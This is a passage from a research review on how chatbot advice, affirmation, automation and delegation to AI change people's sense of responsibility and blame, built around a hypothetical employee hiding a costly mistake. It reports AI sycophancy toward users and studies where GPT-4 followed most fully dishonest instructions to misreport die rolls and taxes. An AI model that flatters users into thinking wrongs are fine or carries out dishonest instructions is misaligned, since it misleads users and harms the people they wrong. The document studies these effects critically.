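By searching for particular words, the researchers roughly estimated that about 10% of the discussion expressed positive feelings about this behaviour and about 9% expressed concern. People who post on a ChatGPT forum are not typical of users in general, and their posts can't show what would have happened to them without ChatGPT, or with a chatbot that was kind but less agreeable. In the three-week experiment, affirming AI did no more for people's emotional well-being than neutral or challenging AI. But that sample represented the general population, so its averages might not show a benefit to a few people in distress.

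Some of the Reddit users compared ChatGPT to a therapist, citing the psychologist Carl Rogers's principle of unconditional positive regard. The comparison supports accepting users, but not necessarily approving of what they did. A therapist can accept a client as a person, and take her guilt seriously, without agreeing that she was right to deceive a colleague. A chatbot could likewise tell Ruth that she was frightened and that many people would have been tempted to stay silent, and then ask what will happen to Owen. Such a reply would not necessarily raise a model's endorsement rate, because Cheng and colleagues count approval of actions.

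Users in the same discussions also worried about people who came to depend on ChatGPT's praise, or who cut themselves off from friends because it told them their friends were the problem. Affirmation can be most dangerous for some of the people who seem to need it most. Cheng and colleagues note that reports have linked it to self-harm and suicide, which has led to lawsuits.

A chatbot also has trouble telling who blames themselves too much, because it usually hears only one side. Someone whose manager bullies her might write that she made a mistake, was terrified of the consequences and has felt awful ever since. Ruth could truthfully write the same thing without mentioning that Owen is about to take the blame, and whether she deserves reassurance depends on that fact.

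## How advice and affirmation differ

Ruth could end up equally untroubled about Owen after advice or after affirmation, but for different reasons. If the chatbot advised her to keep quiet, she might think her silence was wrong but partly the chatbot's fault. If it approved of her silence afterwards, she might think there was nothing to blame anyone for. A conceptual paper, *Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships*, mentions both that people may shift responsibility for what they did ("ChatGPT told me to do that") and that they may seek validation for something they already intended to do.

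### A simple model

A simple equation helps to keep these apart. It is only an aid to thought, not a finding:

felt blame = judged wrongness × share kept

Judged wrongness is how bad Ruth thinks her silence was, from 0 to 100. The share kept is how much of the responsibility she accepts as her own, from 0 to 1. Advice can lower the share, because she can say that the chatbot told her to do it. Affirmation lowers the wrongness. With invented numbers:

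| What happened | Judged wrongness | Share kept | Felt blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth never asked a chatbot | 80 | 1 | 80 |
| She followed advice to keep quiet | 80 | 0.4 | 32 |
| She heard afterwards that silence was fine | 32 | 1 | 32 |
| Both | 32 | 0.4 | 12.8 |

If a researcher only asked Ruth how much she blamed herself, advice and affirmation would look the same. But after advice she still thinks somebody did something seriously wrong, and she may blame the chatbot, its maker or nobody in particular for the other 48 points, whereas after affirmation she thinks nobody deserves those points. If the chatbot convinced her that silence wasn't wrong at all, she would think nobody deserved any blame.

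The equation also implies that people have less to gain from blaming the AI once it has reassured them. If Ruth cuts her share from 1 to 0.4, her blame falls by 48 points when she rates the wrongness at 80, but by only 19.2 when she rates it at 32.

### What the model predicts

Suppose Owen finds out and asks Ruth why she said nothing. If she followed a chatbot's advice, she is likely to mention it as her excuse. If the chatbot only affirmed her choice, she doesn't need an excuse and is more likely to defend the silence itself. She might still mention the chatbot, but to support her own judgement ("even ChatGPT thought it was fair"). Researchers would therefore have to record how people mention the AI as well as whether they do.

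Ruth should also be readier to call the decision her own after affirmation, since she made it before she asked. She would then resemble Milgram's participants, who, according to the theory of engaged followership, accepted what they did and thought it was right. But people can claim a decision and still use the AI to feel better about it. In *The Interviewer's Perspective* (2026), a study of interviewers who received suggested questions from an AI, one participant insisted that asking such a question would be "my responsibility" because he chose to ask it, though he also said he would feel "less guilty" if it backfired. He is only one person, but his answer suggests that researchers should ask separately whether people claim a decision and whether they accept the blame for it.

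The equation alone predicts no difference in apologies, because Ruth feels 32 points of blame either way. Apologies would differ only if people apologise partly because they think somebody has been wronged, whoever is to blame. In that case, Ruth might tell Owen after advice that she is sorry and should never have listened to the chatbot. After affirmation, she would see little to be sorry for. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants apologised less after affirmation than after criticism, but no group received advice.

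New evidence of harm should raise felt blame much more after affirmation than after advice. Suppose Ruth learns that Owen has lost his job, and now rates the wrongness of her silence at 100. If she had followed advice and still keeps a 0.4 share of the responsibility, her felt blame rises from 32 to 40. If she had received affirmation, it rises from 32 to 100. Reminding her instead that the chatbot had no power over her could restore her full share after advice, raising her felt blame from 32 to 80. After affirmation, the reminder would change nothing because she already accepts full responsibility for the decision.

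This assumes that Ruth takes the news about Owen at face value. Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) review research on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, in *What's the Difference?*. The bias is stronger when people are committed to a belief or want it to be true, when the evidence is ambiguous, and when they trust a source that supports the belief. Much of this could apply to Ruth, who might decide that Owen's manager had wanted to get rid of him anyway. If the news raised her wrongness rating to only 35, she would feel less to blame than after advice, and the prediction would be wrong.

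### Where the model fails

In a die-rolling experiment by Leib and colleagues, advice to lie made lying seem more justifiable, so advice can change more than a person's share of responsibility. People who read AI advice to lie without knowing its source rated lying as 41 out of 100 on average for how justifiable it was, compared with 29 among people who received no advice.

On the crude assumption that wrongness is 100 minus justifiability, AI advice to lie lowered wrongness from 71 to 59, or by about 17%. Yet participants kept about the same share of responsibility as after advice to be honest. The advice to lie therefore seems to have had the effect that the model predicts for affirmation. Advice also changed what people thought was right in the bridge dilemma, which is consistent with this.

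Participants' beliefs about lying and how they divided responsibility don't fully explain what they did, even together. Average die reports were 0.59 higher after AI advice to lie than after AI advice to be honest. When Leib and colleagues adjusted for both factors, a gap of 0.40 remained. Single questions measure beliefs imprecisely, so beliefs may matter more than this suggests. But some participants may have followed the advice without finding lying more acceptable or feeling less responsible.

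In Kirchkamp and Strobel's dictator game, people who shared the decision felt clearly less responsible than those who decided alone, but expected to feel almost as guilty. This is also a problem for treating guilt as wrongness multiplied by responsibility, because guilt should then have fallen in proportion to responsibility.

Affirmation also overlaps with advice, since approving a planned action works much like advising it. Cheng and colleagues counted such approval along with approval of past actions. If Ruth tells the chatbot that she plans to keep quiet and it agrees, she can later say that it told her this was fine.

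In the live-chat experiment, Cheng and colleagues tried to keep advice out by instructing both chatbots not to suggest any action unless the user asked about a specific one. Ibrahim and colleagues gave their affirming chatbot the same instruction when they tested warning labels. But a participant could still ask "Should I apologize?", and a chatbot instructed to treat the user as justified might well answer no. Some of the fall in willingness to apologize may therefore come from advice. The researchers could check this by comparing the chats in which participants asked what to do with those in which they didn't.

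### Responsibility is not a fixed amount

The word "share" is also misleading because it implies that people divide a fixed amount of responsibility. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed him, neither is less responsible because the other also fired. Repayment is different because Ruth's company can recover its £4,000 only once.

People don't divide a fixed amount of responsibility between a person and an AI. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) asked 746 people about a driver whose AI assistant was either active or switched off. Participants rated the responsibility of the driver and the AI separately, on scales from −100 to 100. When there was a crash, the driver's rating was 28 points lower with the assistant active than with it switched off, and the AI's was 47 points higher. When the driver avoided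 a crash, the driver's rating was 43 points lower and the AI's was 137 points higher. In both cases, the AI's rating rose by more than the driver's fell.

Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, found a similar mismatch. They had 300 people read about a legal decision that turned out badly, in one of three versions, and rate the human reviewer and the AI from 1 to 7:

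| Role of the AI | Human's responsibility | AI's responsibility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds and organises documents | 5.56 | 1.99 | 7.55 |
| Recommends a decision that the human can change | 4.44 | 3.22 | 7.66 |
| Does most of the analysis before the human confirms | 3.87 | 4.76 | 8.63 |

Between the first two rows, responsibility seems to shift from the human to the AI, since the human lost about as much as the AI gained. Between the second and third rows, the AI gained 1.54 points but the human lost only 0.57. The versions also differed in how much power the human had to intervene, so the AI's role may not explain all of these changes.

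Participants in both experiments judged somebody else, and people may judge themselves differently. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants imagined assessing loan applications with either an AI or a human colleague. The hypothesis was that those paired with the AI would hold themselves more responsible for a bad outcome.

The model works better if the second term is simply how responsible Ruth feels, with no assumption about where the rest goes.

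### Proposing a choice and approving one

No published experiment seems to compare how responsible people feel when an AI proposes a choice and when it approves one they have already made. The closest research is mostly about medical diagnosis, where researchers have varied whether the AI's answer matches the person's and whether it comes first.

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues had 81 people read descriptions of symptoms, choose one of three diagnoses and rate their confidence. An AI voice then either agreed or recommended a different diagnosis, and participants chose again. They changed their answer in 45.7% of trials where the AI disagreed and 1.2% where it agreed. Their confidence rose after agreement but barely changed after disagreement. The researchers had arranged for the AI to agree or disagree regardless of what the participant chose, so its agreement was not evidence that the participant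 was right.

If moral judgements work the same way, an AI's proposal could change what Ruth does, while its approval could make her surer that what she has already done was right, and so less likely to change her mind when she sees later evidence. But nobody in this experiment had done anything wrong, and the researchers didn't ask about responsibility.

Agreement is more informative when the adviser reaches an opinion independently, which a chatbot may fail to do once it knows the user's answer. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested a customised version of GPT-4 with 70 doctors. Some saw its opinion before giving their own, while others answered first, then pasted their answers in with the case to get a second opinion. The model's instructions were to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but in the transcripts those answers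 appeared to influence it anyway. The doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, but the difference was not reliable. Ruth usually has to reveal what she did to ask about it, so she could easily mistake a repetition of her own view for a second opinion.

Whether people make their own judgment before or after seeing the AI's advice also affects how readily they accept it. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of dogs. Those who recorded their own findings first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their answers when it disagreed. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises research in which deciding first reduced people's reliance on mistaken AI recommendations,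 while seeing the AI's answer first made them faster and more confident.

Deciding first might therefore help Ruth resist bad advice and see the choice as her own. But it could also make her less willing to listen if the chatbot tells her to confess. These experiments can't show how responsible she would feel, because they mainly measured accuracy, agreement, time and confidence. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) measured similar outcomes in *Does More Advice Help?*, which studied second opinions from other people alongside an AI's recommendation.

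### A direct test

A direct test needs a wrong that participants really commit and can put right. It might work like this:

1. Strangers do a paid task in pairs. One of them, who is in Ruth's position, learns that her mistake has cost her partner £3. The partner sees only the smaller payment.
2. A computer assigns the people in Ruth's position to four groups. Those in the advice group hear a chatbot recommend silence and then decide whether to own up. The others decide first. The affirmation group then hears that their decision was right, the neutral group gets a reply that passes no judgement, and the last group gets no reply.
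3. Everyone rates how wrong it is to keep quiet, how responsible they feel, how responsible the chatbot is (if they used one) and how guilty they feel.
4. They learn that the lost £3 also cost the partner a place in a better-paid task, and give the same ratings again.
5. The partner asks what happened. Participants can reply and can send the partner some of their own pay.

The last step gives people a real chance to make amends, and their replies would show whether they apologise and whether they use the chatbot as an excuse. The researchers should reimburse the partners for their losses at the end.

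The experiment needs both a neutral reply and no reply because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. If people who got a neutral reply felt better than those who got none, they might have taken it as approval too. The researchers could ask them whether they thought the chatbot approved.

Questions about ownership could come from *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026), in which people who had prepared for a negotiation rated whether the preparation felt like their own work, whether it reflected their own reasoning and whether they felt responsible for its content. This experiment should keep the three ratings separate, because an average would hide people who say the decision was the chatbot's idea but still take full responsibility for it.

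A harder problem is that advice will persuade some people to keep quiet who would otherwise have owned up. They may feel worse about their silence than people who chose it unprompted, so comparing only the silent participants would be misleading. A stricter version of the experiment could first ask everyone what they are inclined to do. Of those inclined to keep quiet, half would be told "I recommend keeping quiet" by a chatbot that supposedly hasn't seen their answer. The other half would be told "You're right to keep quiet" by one that has. Both groups would get the same verdict at the same point, and the only difference would be whether the chatbot proposed silence or approved of it. But stating an inclination first might make everyone feel that the decision was theirs.

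The model would gain support if advice mainly lowered how responsible people felt and affirmation mainly lowered how wrong they rated the act. The die-rolling results suggest that both might mainly lower ratings of wrongness. If so, people who say "it told me to" may offer that excuse only once somebody challenges them. The researchers could check this by comparing the private ratings with the replies to the partner.

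Such an experiment would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, a common rule of thumb is:

people per group ≈ 16 / d²

In the live chat, people who received affirmation and people who received criticism differed by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation in their willingness to make amends, judging by the published confidence interval. Detecting a difference that size would take about 250 people per group. The difference between affirmation and no reply is probably smaller. If it were a tenth of a standard deviation, detecting it would take 1,600 people per group.

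## When AI narrows the options or carries out the act

Ruth can read a chatbot's answer, however persuasive, and still tell Owen the truth. She has less control if her company's software drafts a reply to Owen and gives her only a "Send" button. She has even less if she tells an AI agent to deal with his questions and never reads what it writes. Moral responsibility usually requires control, so Ruth might be right to feel less responsible if the software has removed the honest option, but that feeling is harder to justify if she gave up control herself.

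### Automation bias

People can also keep full control over a decision and fail to use it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes two kinds of mistake that result. People make errors of commission when they act on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the machine gave no warning. If Ruth overlooked the wrong quantity because she expected the ordering software to flag it, she made an error of omission.

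The bias can be very strong. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, cites an experiment in which 39 of 40 participants followed the machine when it was wrong, although they could have checked other information that contradicted it. Expertise only partly protects against the bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

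One reason people miss an AI's errors is that checking takes effort. The International AI Safety Report (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct its errors when doing so took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Explanations from the AI often don't help. Romeo and Conti found that explanations can even strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI.

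These experiments measured mistakes, not how responsible people felt. A radiologist who accepts a wrong suggestion may feel entirely responsible for the patient and simply believe the suggestion is correct. Not knowing that it is wrong is a weak excuse if she could have found out by looking more carefully.

Responsibility may also affect how carefully people check. Cummings describes a flight-simulator experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which participants who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer errors of both kinds than those who did not. If software makes people feel that nobody will ask them about a decision, they may check it less and miss errors that somebody should answer for.

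### The moral buffer

Cummings argues that software can also distance people from the harm they do. She calls an interface or procedure that does this a moral buffer. One of her examples is APACHE, a scoring system that hospitals use to judge when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant doctors to consult it and then decide for themselves. But doctors who have often seen it predict accurately might start to treat its output as the decision, and could then tell themselves that the computer had turned off the life support.

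A moral buffer is a feature of equipment or a procedure that makes it easier for people to do what Bandura calls moral disengagement, which happens in their own minds. Designers can therefore add a buffer by accident. Cummings criticises a program for planning military missions because its help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog, which she thought could make planners feel more detached from the deaths they were planning.

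A buffer could work in two ways. Someone who fires a missile from 1,000 miles away may think less about the people it will kill but still accept that he fired it. Or he may think that the computer chose the target and he only followed its recommendation. Only the second makes him feel less responsible. As Cummings accepts, some distance can also be useful, because doctors and police officers could hardly do their jobs without it.

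Her evidence is mostly indirect. She draws on Milgram's finding that people were more willing to give shocks when the victim was out of sight, and on interviews with 29 computer science students, who held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. Neither study compared people making the same harmful decision with and without an automated recommendation. The paper identifies a plausible danger, but later experiments had to test whether people actually felt less responsible.

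### Overseeing a drone

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how responsible people feel when software removes options. Their 274 participants supervised a delivery drone in ten short videos. In each video, the drone ran into a problem, such as bad weather or a broken camera. The video then stopped, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all.

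A simulated AI let some participants choose from all six actions. For the others, it greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one to choose from. In the first nine rounds, the correct action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash for all participants. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that they, the system and its developer were each responsible for the crash.

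People with only one available action felt less responsible than people with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly from each other. People with one option also saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash, and felt they understood it less well. The restriction therefore weakened participants' sense of control and knowledge, the two usual conditions for moral responsibility.

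The results do not clearly show that the responsibility participants gave up moved to the developer or the AI, which should have raised the ratings of one or the other. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between groups. According to the paper's abstract, ratings of the AI did not change either, but the results section reports a significant difference between people with one option and people with six, without clearly giving the direction.

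Whichever way it went, this difference was much weaker than the one in participants' ratings of themselves. Faas and colleagues used a statistical test that ranks everyone's answers, and a common estimate of how much of the variation in those ranks depends on the number of options is:

share explained = H / (n − 1)

Based on the test result (H), the number of options explains about 36% of the variation in people's own responsibility (H = 98.87) and about 4% of the variation in the AI's responsibility (H = 11.35). If participants did shift some responsibility to the AI, it was probably only a small part of what they stopped accepting themselves, and the rest seems to have disappeared.

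Participants may have assigned some of the responsibility to parties the questionnaire left out. Faas and colleagues point out that they did not ask about the organisation that employs the overseer or the one that operates the drone. Participants may also have seen the crash as bad luck, for which nobody needs to answer. And the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" could mean either that the speaker caused the crash or that the speaker deserves blame for it.

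The lower ratings may have been accurate. Someone who can only press one button or let the drone crash has little control over what happens. In the last round, people with six options couldn't have saved the drone either, but they didn't know that. They could look back at the five actions they hadn't chosen and think one might have worked. Felt responsibility seems to have depended on how much control people thought they had, since their actual control over that crash was the same in every group.

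### Token choices

Faas and colleagues find these results encouraging for designers, because software can apparently remove four of six options without making people feel less responsible, provided that it leaves them a meaningful choice. But participants made better decisions only when the AI left them a single option, which also made them feel less responsible. With two or four options, they were no more accurate than with six.

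A company might be tempted to get around this by offering a second button that makes no real difference. Suppose Ruth's software lets her send its misleading reply to Owen either now or tomorrow morning. Neither option helps Owen, but choosing between them might make her feel more responsible than if she could only press "Send". Her employer could then point out that a human had approved the message.

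People do recognize some token choices. Participants with one available action could always reject it, but they did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions, and having that option evidently did not make them feel as responsible as people who could choose between two actions. Rejecting the action was not much of an alternative because it would not have saved the drone.

In the last round, every action led to a crash, yet people with two options felt about as responsible as people with six. This suggests that a better-disguised token choice would make people feel responsible, so feeling responsible doesn't prove that an overseer had any real control. The experiment didn't test how responsible people feel when they can tell that one of two options is hopeless, or when they face such choices every day and learn that their decisions change nothing.

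This matters for laws that require a human to oversee an AI system, because people may take an overseer's acceptance of responsibility as evidence that the oversight works. Faas and colleagues argue that a token choice should not count. Such a choice also seems unfair to the overseer, who may feel guilty about an accident that the software made unavoidable.

### Cheating through a machine

People who delegate give up control by choice. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied whether this makes them more willing to cheat. Participants saw the results of ten die rolls and earned one US cent for each point they reported. Honest reports would earn about 35 cents on average, and ten sixes would earn 60. Some participants reported the numbers themselves. Others had a machine do it and gave it instructions in one of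 three ways:

- They wrote rules that told the machine which number to report for each possible roll.
- They chose training data from three sets of example reports, which were honest, partly dishonest or always six.
- They set a goal on a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

| How participants reported their rolls | Percentage who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
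| Through a machine, with rules | about 75% |
| Through a machine, with training data | about 50% |
| Through a machine, with a goal | about 15% |

These rates come from two studies with very similar results. In the first, 597 participants had to use the method the researchers assigned them. In the second, 801 participants could choose to report the numbers themselves instead of delegating, and about half did, whichever kind of machine they were offered.

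Vague goals let people benefit from cheating without asking for it. Someone who writes a rule has to spell out the lie, for example by telling the machine to report a six whenever she rolls a two. With the dial, she only asks for profit and leaves the machine to work out that this requires false reports, though she can expect them. In *Tempted to cheat?*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview about the research, Zoe Rahwan compares this to asking somebody to minimise your tax bill and then looking the other way.

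Honesty fell from 95% to 75% even though the rules were completely explicit, so vagueness can't be the full explanation. Köbis and colleagues had not expected this. Perhaps people find it easier to plan a lie once than to repeat it after each roll, or find it easier to lie when a machine reports the result for them.

Some participants may also have misunderstood the dial. Only one end stood purely for accuracy, so a middle setting could have looked like a sensible compromise. But according to a Max Planck Institute for Human Development press release with the same title as the paper, between a third and a half of the people who set a goal cheated as much as they could, which is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. The finding also held when the ends of the dial were relabelled to refer only to how far the machine should prioritise profit.

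Nils Köbis mentions a follow-up led by Neele Engelmann in which people were less likely to misuse a setting called "maximize cheating" than one called "maximize profit". Explaining how the system worked did not reduce misuse. So people may be comfortable with cheating if they don't have to call it cheating, though some may have thought that an experimenter who offers a profit setting wants them to use it.

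### People ask, machines comply

Köbis and colleagues infer from people's choices that delegating to AI makes dishonesty morally easier. They did not show directly that it makes people feel less responsible for cheating, and when they asked about moral emotions at the end of each study, they found no clear pattern. A participant who sets the dial to profit might think the machine is partly to blame for the false reports, but she could make the same choice while accepting all the responsibility and thinking that asking for profit isn't really lying.

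It is also unclear whether delegating to a machine differs in this respect from delegating to a person. In a later study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and an AI. By their own account, they asked for some cheating in about a quarter of their instructions, and asked for no more of it from the AI than from the human. In a similar task about declaring income for tax, people told the AI to declare 82.9% of their income on average, compared with 85.0% for a human, a small but statistically reliable difference. Delegating to another person can produce similar excuses, as Bartling and Fischbacher's experiments on blame had already suggested.

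The larger difference was in how often agents followed dishonest instructions. According to the Max Planck Institute, human agents followed 42% of the fully dishonest instructions in the die-roll task, even though refusing lost them money, while GPT-4 followed 93%. In the tax task, the rates were 26% and 61%. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the rates for current models may be different. Still, the gap illustrates a safeguard that people lose when they delegate to AI instead of to one another. If Ruth asked a colleague to mislead Owen, he might refuse and ask why she wanted to hide the mistake, which would give her a chance to reconsider. She wouldn't get that chance from an AI agent that simply sent the email.

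Ruth could also give the agent a vague instruction, such as "Make sure the £4,000 doesn't become a problem", which is closer to the dial than to the rules. If the agent then tells Owen that a supplier raised its prices, she can truthfully say she never asked it to lie. But she would still have given it a goal that was hard to achieve honestly, and she could have read the message before it went out.

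After reporting die rolls themselves and delegating the task to both humans and machines, 74% of participants said they would rather do it themselves in future. This preference was strongest among honest participants, but most of those who cheated shared it. It may have little to do with responsibility, because reporting ten die rolls takes little effort.

### Paying for distance with time

*Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (Tontrup and Sprigman, 2025) comes closer to testing whether people use an AI to get rid of responsibility. Participants divided $10 between themselves and a recipient and could involve ChatGPT in the decision. ChatGPT then carried out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. About 35% of participants involved ChatGPT, even though this made the experiment take much longer, and they gave significantly less than the others.

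In Tontrup and Sprigman's study, participants with a more generous disposition were more likely to involve the AI. Tontrup and Sprigman suggest that generous people have more to gain from sharing responsibility because they feel worse about keeping the money. Without the AI, they would be expected to give more than selfish participants, so any bias from who chose to use it should have made the AI group look more generous. This is a good answer to the objection that people who chose the AI were greedier to begin with.

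The researchers also ran a version in which an ordinary computer program replaced the AI and followed the same steps. This helps separate the effect of the AI's apparent ability to make moral decisions from the effect of putting any software between two people.

Participants who thought the AI was more responsible for the transfer were also more likely to use it. Unlike the die-roll results, this finding uses a measure of responsibility, but the measure covers the AI's responsibility and not the participant's own, and people can hold a machine responsible while still holding themselves responsible. The finding is also a correlation, so some people may have used the AI because they thought it could take responsibility, while others may have adopted that view afterwards to feel better about keeping the money.

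### When delegators rate their own responsibility

Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, asked people directly about their own responsibility. Across two online experiments, 5,639 participants faced a choice between a donation that would buy a mosquito net for one child and one that would buy vitamin A supplements for seven. They could make the decision themselves or delegate it, either to an AI or to another participant, depending on their group. If they delegated, they would never learn which charity received the money. Their own pay did not depend on the choice, so nobody could profit by delegating.

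The first experiment had 800 participants, mostly students in Karlsruhe. Of those offered an AI, 17% delegated the decision, compared with 6.75% of those offered a human. In the second experiment, the researchers used representative samples from Germany and the United States and also varied whether the donation was real or hypothetical. After deciding, all participants, including those offered only a human, rated how well an AI could make such decisions and moral decisions in general.

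| Delegate on offer | Donation | Delegated | Average rating of AI's ability (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Hypothetical | 25.9% | 2.63 |
| AI | Real | 29.7% | 2.81 |
| Human | Hypothetical | 20.7% | 2.47 |
| Human | Real | 15.9% | 2.47 |

People rated AI's moral ability higher when they could delegate to it, and higher still when the donation was real. Hüholt and Szech think participants talked themselves into this view. Someone who wants to avoid a difficult decision can hand it over with a clear conscience if she believes the AI will decide well, and this belief is more useful when children's lives may depend on the result. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so participants' earlier views of AI can't explain the differences.

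A less cynical explanation is that participants might assume researchers wouldn't offer them an AI that was bad at the task, especially if it would control real donations. The ratings would then rise because participants took the offer as a recommendation. In any case, most participants did not persuade themselves that AI is good at moral decisions. The changes are small, and even the highest average is below the midpoint of the scale.

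On a five-point scale, people who delegated the decision rated their responsibility an average of 0.76 points lower than people who kept it, and this gap was 0.24 points wider when the delegate was an AI rather than a human. Two-thirds of the extra 0.24 points came from people who kept the decision, who felt 0.16 points more responsible if they had turned down an AI than if they had turned down a human. People who delegated to an AI felt only about 0.08 points less responsible than people who delegated to a human.

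These ratings also combined how responsible people felt, how responsible they liked to be and how much moral obligation they felt. Someone who dislikes responsibility would score low on at least one of these and would probably be more willing to delegate. So the experiment can't show how much of the gap delegation caused. A better test would assign some people to delegate and others to decide, then measure only how responsible they felt.

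The reasons people gave in the first experiment add to the uncertainty. Among those who delegated to a human, 44% said they wanted to hand over responsibility, compared with 19% of those who delegated to an AI. The AI group was more likely to say that the delegate would make a better decision (44%, compared with 4%). At face value, this means that people use humans to escape responsibility and AI to get good decisions. Hüholt and Szech's theory could also explain the difference, since people who have convinced themselves that the AI is better no longer need to mention responsibility. But because the theory fits either reason, neither gives it much support. The percentages also come from only about 68 people who chose an AI and 27 who chose a human.

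People also delegated more when they found the decision hard. In the second experiment, 41% of those who called it very difficult delegated, compared with 17% of those who called it very easy. Krügel and colleagues similarly suggested that people follow moral advice to escape from a dilemma. Delegating offers a more complete escape, because the person never has to choose an option or see the result.

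### Agency over the command and the outcome

Ruth may give an instruction and learn days later what the agent did with it. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) reports experiments on a much faster version of this sequence, using a scripted computer rather than an AI. In the second experiment, 50 participants pressed a key, a synthetic voice said "left" or "right", and a character in a simple game moved that way and won or lost points. In some rounds participants chose the direction with an arrow key, and in others they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random.

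Didion and colleagues used intentional binding, the apparent shortening of the gap between an action and its effect, as a sign of how much agency people felt. Participants underestimated the gap between their key press and the voice, but not the gap between the voice and the movement. The researchers conclude that people felt agency over the computer's first response but not over the final outcome. Choosing the direction made no difference.

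Two features of the study call for caution about this conclusion, besides the general dispute about what binding measures. The computer produced the events at both ends of the later gap, so there was no action by the participant to bind to the movement. The researchers also adjusted the estimates for the length of each gap, which normally makes the scores average about zero across the whole experiment, so if one gap scores below zero, the other has to score above it. The results are good evidence that binding was weaker for the later step, but not that people felt no agency over it at all.

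Participants also rated how much they had caused the character's movement. They mostly said they had caused it when they had chosen the direction, and that they hadn't when they had pressed the space bar. Their ratings after pressing the space bar were low even when the character won points, so they weren't simply taking credit for success. People can therefore lack an immediate feeling of agency over an outcome and still judge, when asked, that they brought it about.

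Making a ghost move left is not a moral act, and nobody rated blame or guilt. But if the result carries over to moral acts, Ruth would be more likely to see a misleading email as her own doing if she had told the agent what to write than if she had told it to deal with Owen. The comparison with the space bar is inexact because pressing it had no influence on the direction, whereas a vague instruction can make a lie very likely, as the dial did in the die-roll task. Ruth might wrongly judge that she had as little to do with the email as the players had with a random move.

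Didion and colleagues recommend designing systems that make people reflect on what they have caused, because people can't rely on an immediate feeling of agency. An email agent could show Ruth its reply and ask whether she wants to tell Owen that the supplier raised its prices. She would then have to approve that specific lie. The researchers did not test such a prompt, and if it appeared before every email, she might soon click "yes" without reading it.

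## How other people assign blame when AI was involved

If Owen finds out that Ruth hid her mistake, she may tell him that a chatbot advised her to. Owen has little reason to be generous, because he took the blame for her error and may suspect that she asked the chatbot only to have an excuse. Researchers have tested how well such excuses work by asking onlookers to judge or punish people who acted on advice.

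### Human advisers as an excuse

In *Moral Perceptions of Advised Actions*, Coffman and Gotthard-Real (2019) studied whether an organisation can avoid blame for an unpopular decision if an adviser recommends it. The advisers in the study had a financial reason to tell decision-makers what they wanted to hear, and everyone knew this. People still punished selfish decisions substantially less when an adviser had recommended them.

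Advice seems to have made the selfish act look more necessary, as when a company closes a factory on a consultant's recommendation. But Coffman and Gotthard-Real ran further versions of the experiment and found that this did not fully explain the leniency, because advice also made the act seem less immoral. There was also some evidence that selfish decision-makers behaved more selfishly when advisers were available.

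A chatbot that readily sides with its users is a little like an adviser with bad incentives. If Owen reacts as these participants did, he may blame Ruth less even though he knows that chatbots tend to tell people what they want to hear.

### Paying to punish

Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, compared AI and human advisers. They first had 60 people choose between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 points and giving 40 to a carbon-offsetting charity. Some read advice from GPT-4 or a person before choosing, and others received none.

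Next, 633 observers in the United States judged these choices. For each one, an observer could spend up to 20 points of their own money on punishment, and every point spent took three from the decision-maker. Observers knew who had written the advice and which option it recommended, but they didn't read it. These are the average amounts they spent on punishing people who kept everything:

| Advice received | All advisers | AI | Human |
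|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.41 | n/a | n/a |
| To be selfish | 4.34 | 4.33 | 4.35 |
| To be prosocial (give to the charity) | 6.12 | 6.03 | 6.21 |

Selfish people lost about 65p of their £4 if they had received no advice and about 52p if they had followed selfish advice, so selfish advice reduced the punishment by about a fifth. Ignoring advice to be prosocial cost selfish people about another 8p.

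Observers may be lenient partly because they approve of people who take advice. They punished even people who gave to the charity slightly more if those people had ignored selfish advice. But following advice reduced punishment by 1.78 points for selfish people and only 0.50 for prosocial ones, so approval of taking advice doesn't explain all of the leniency.

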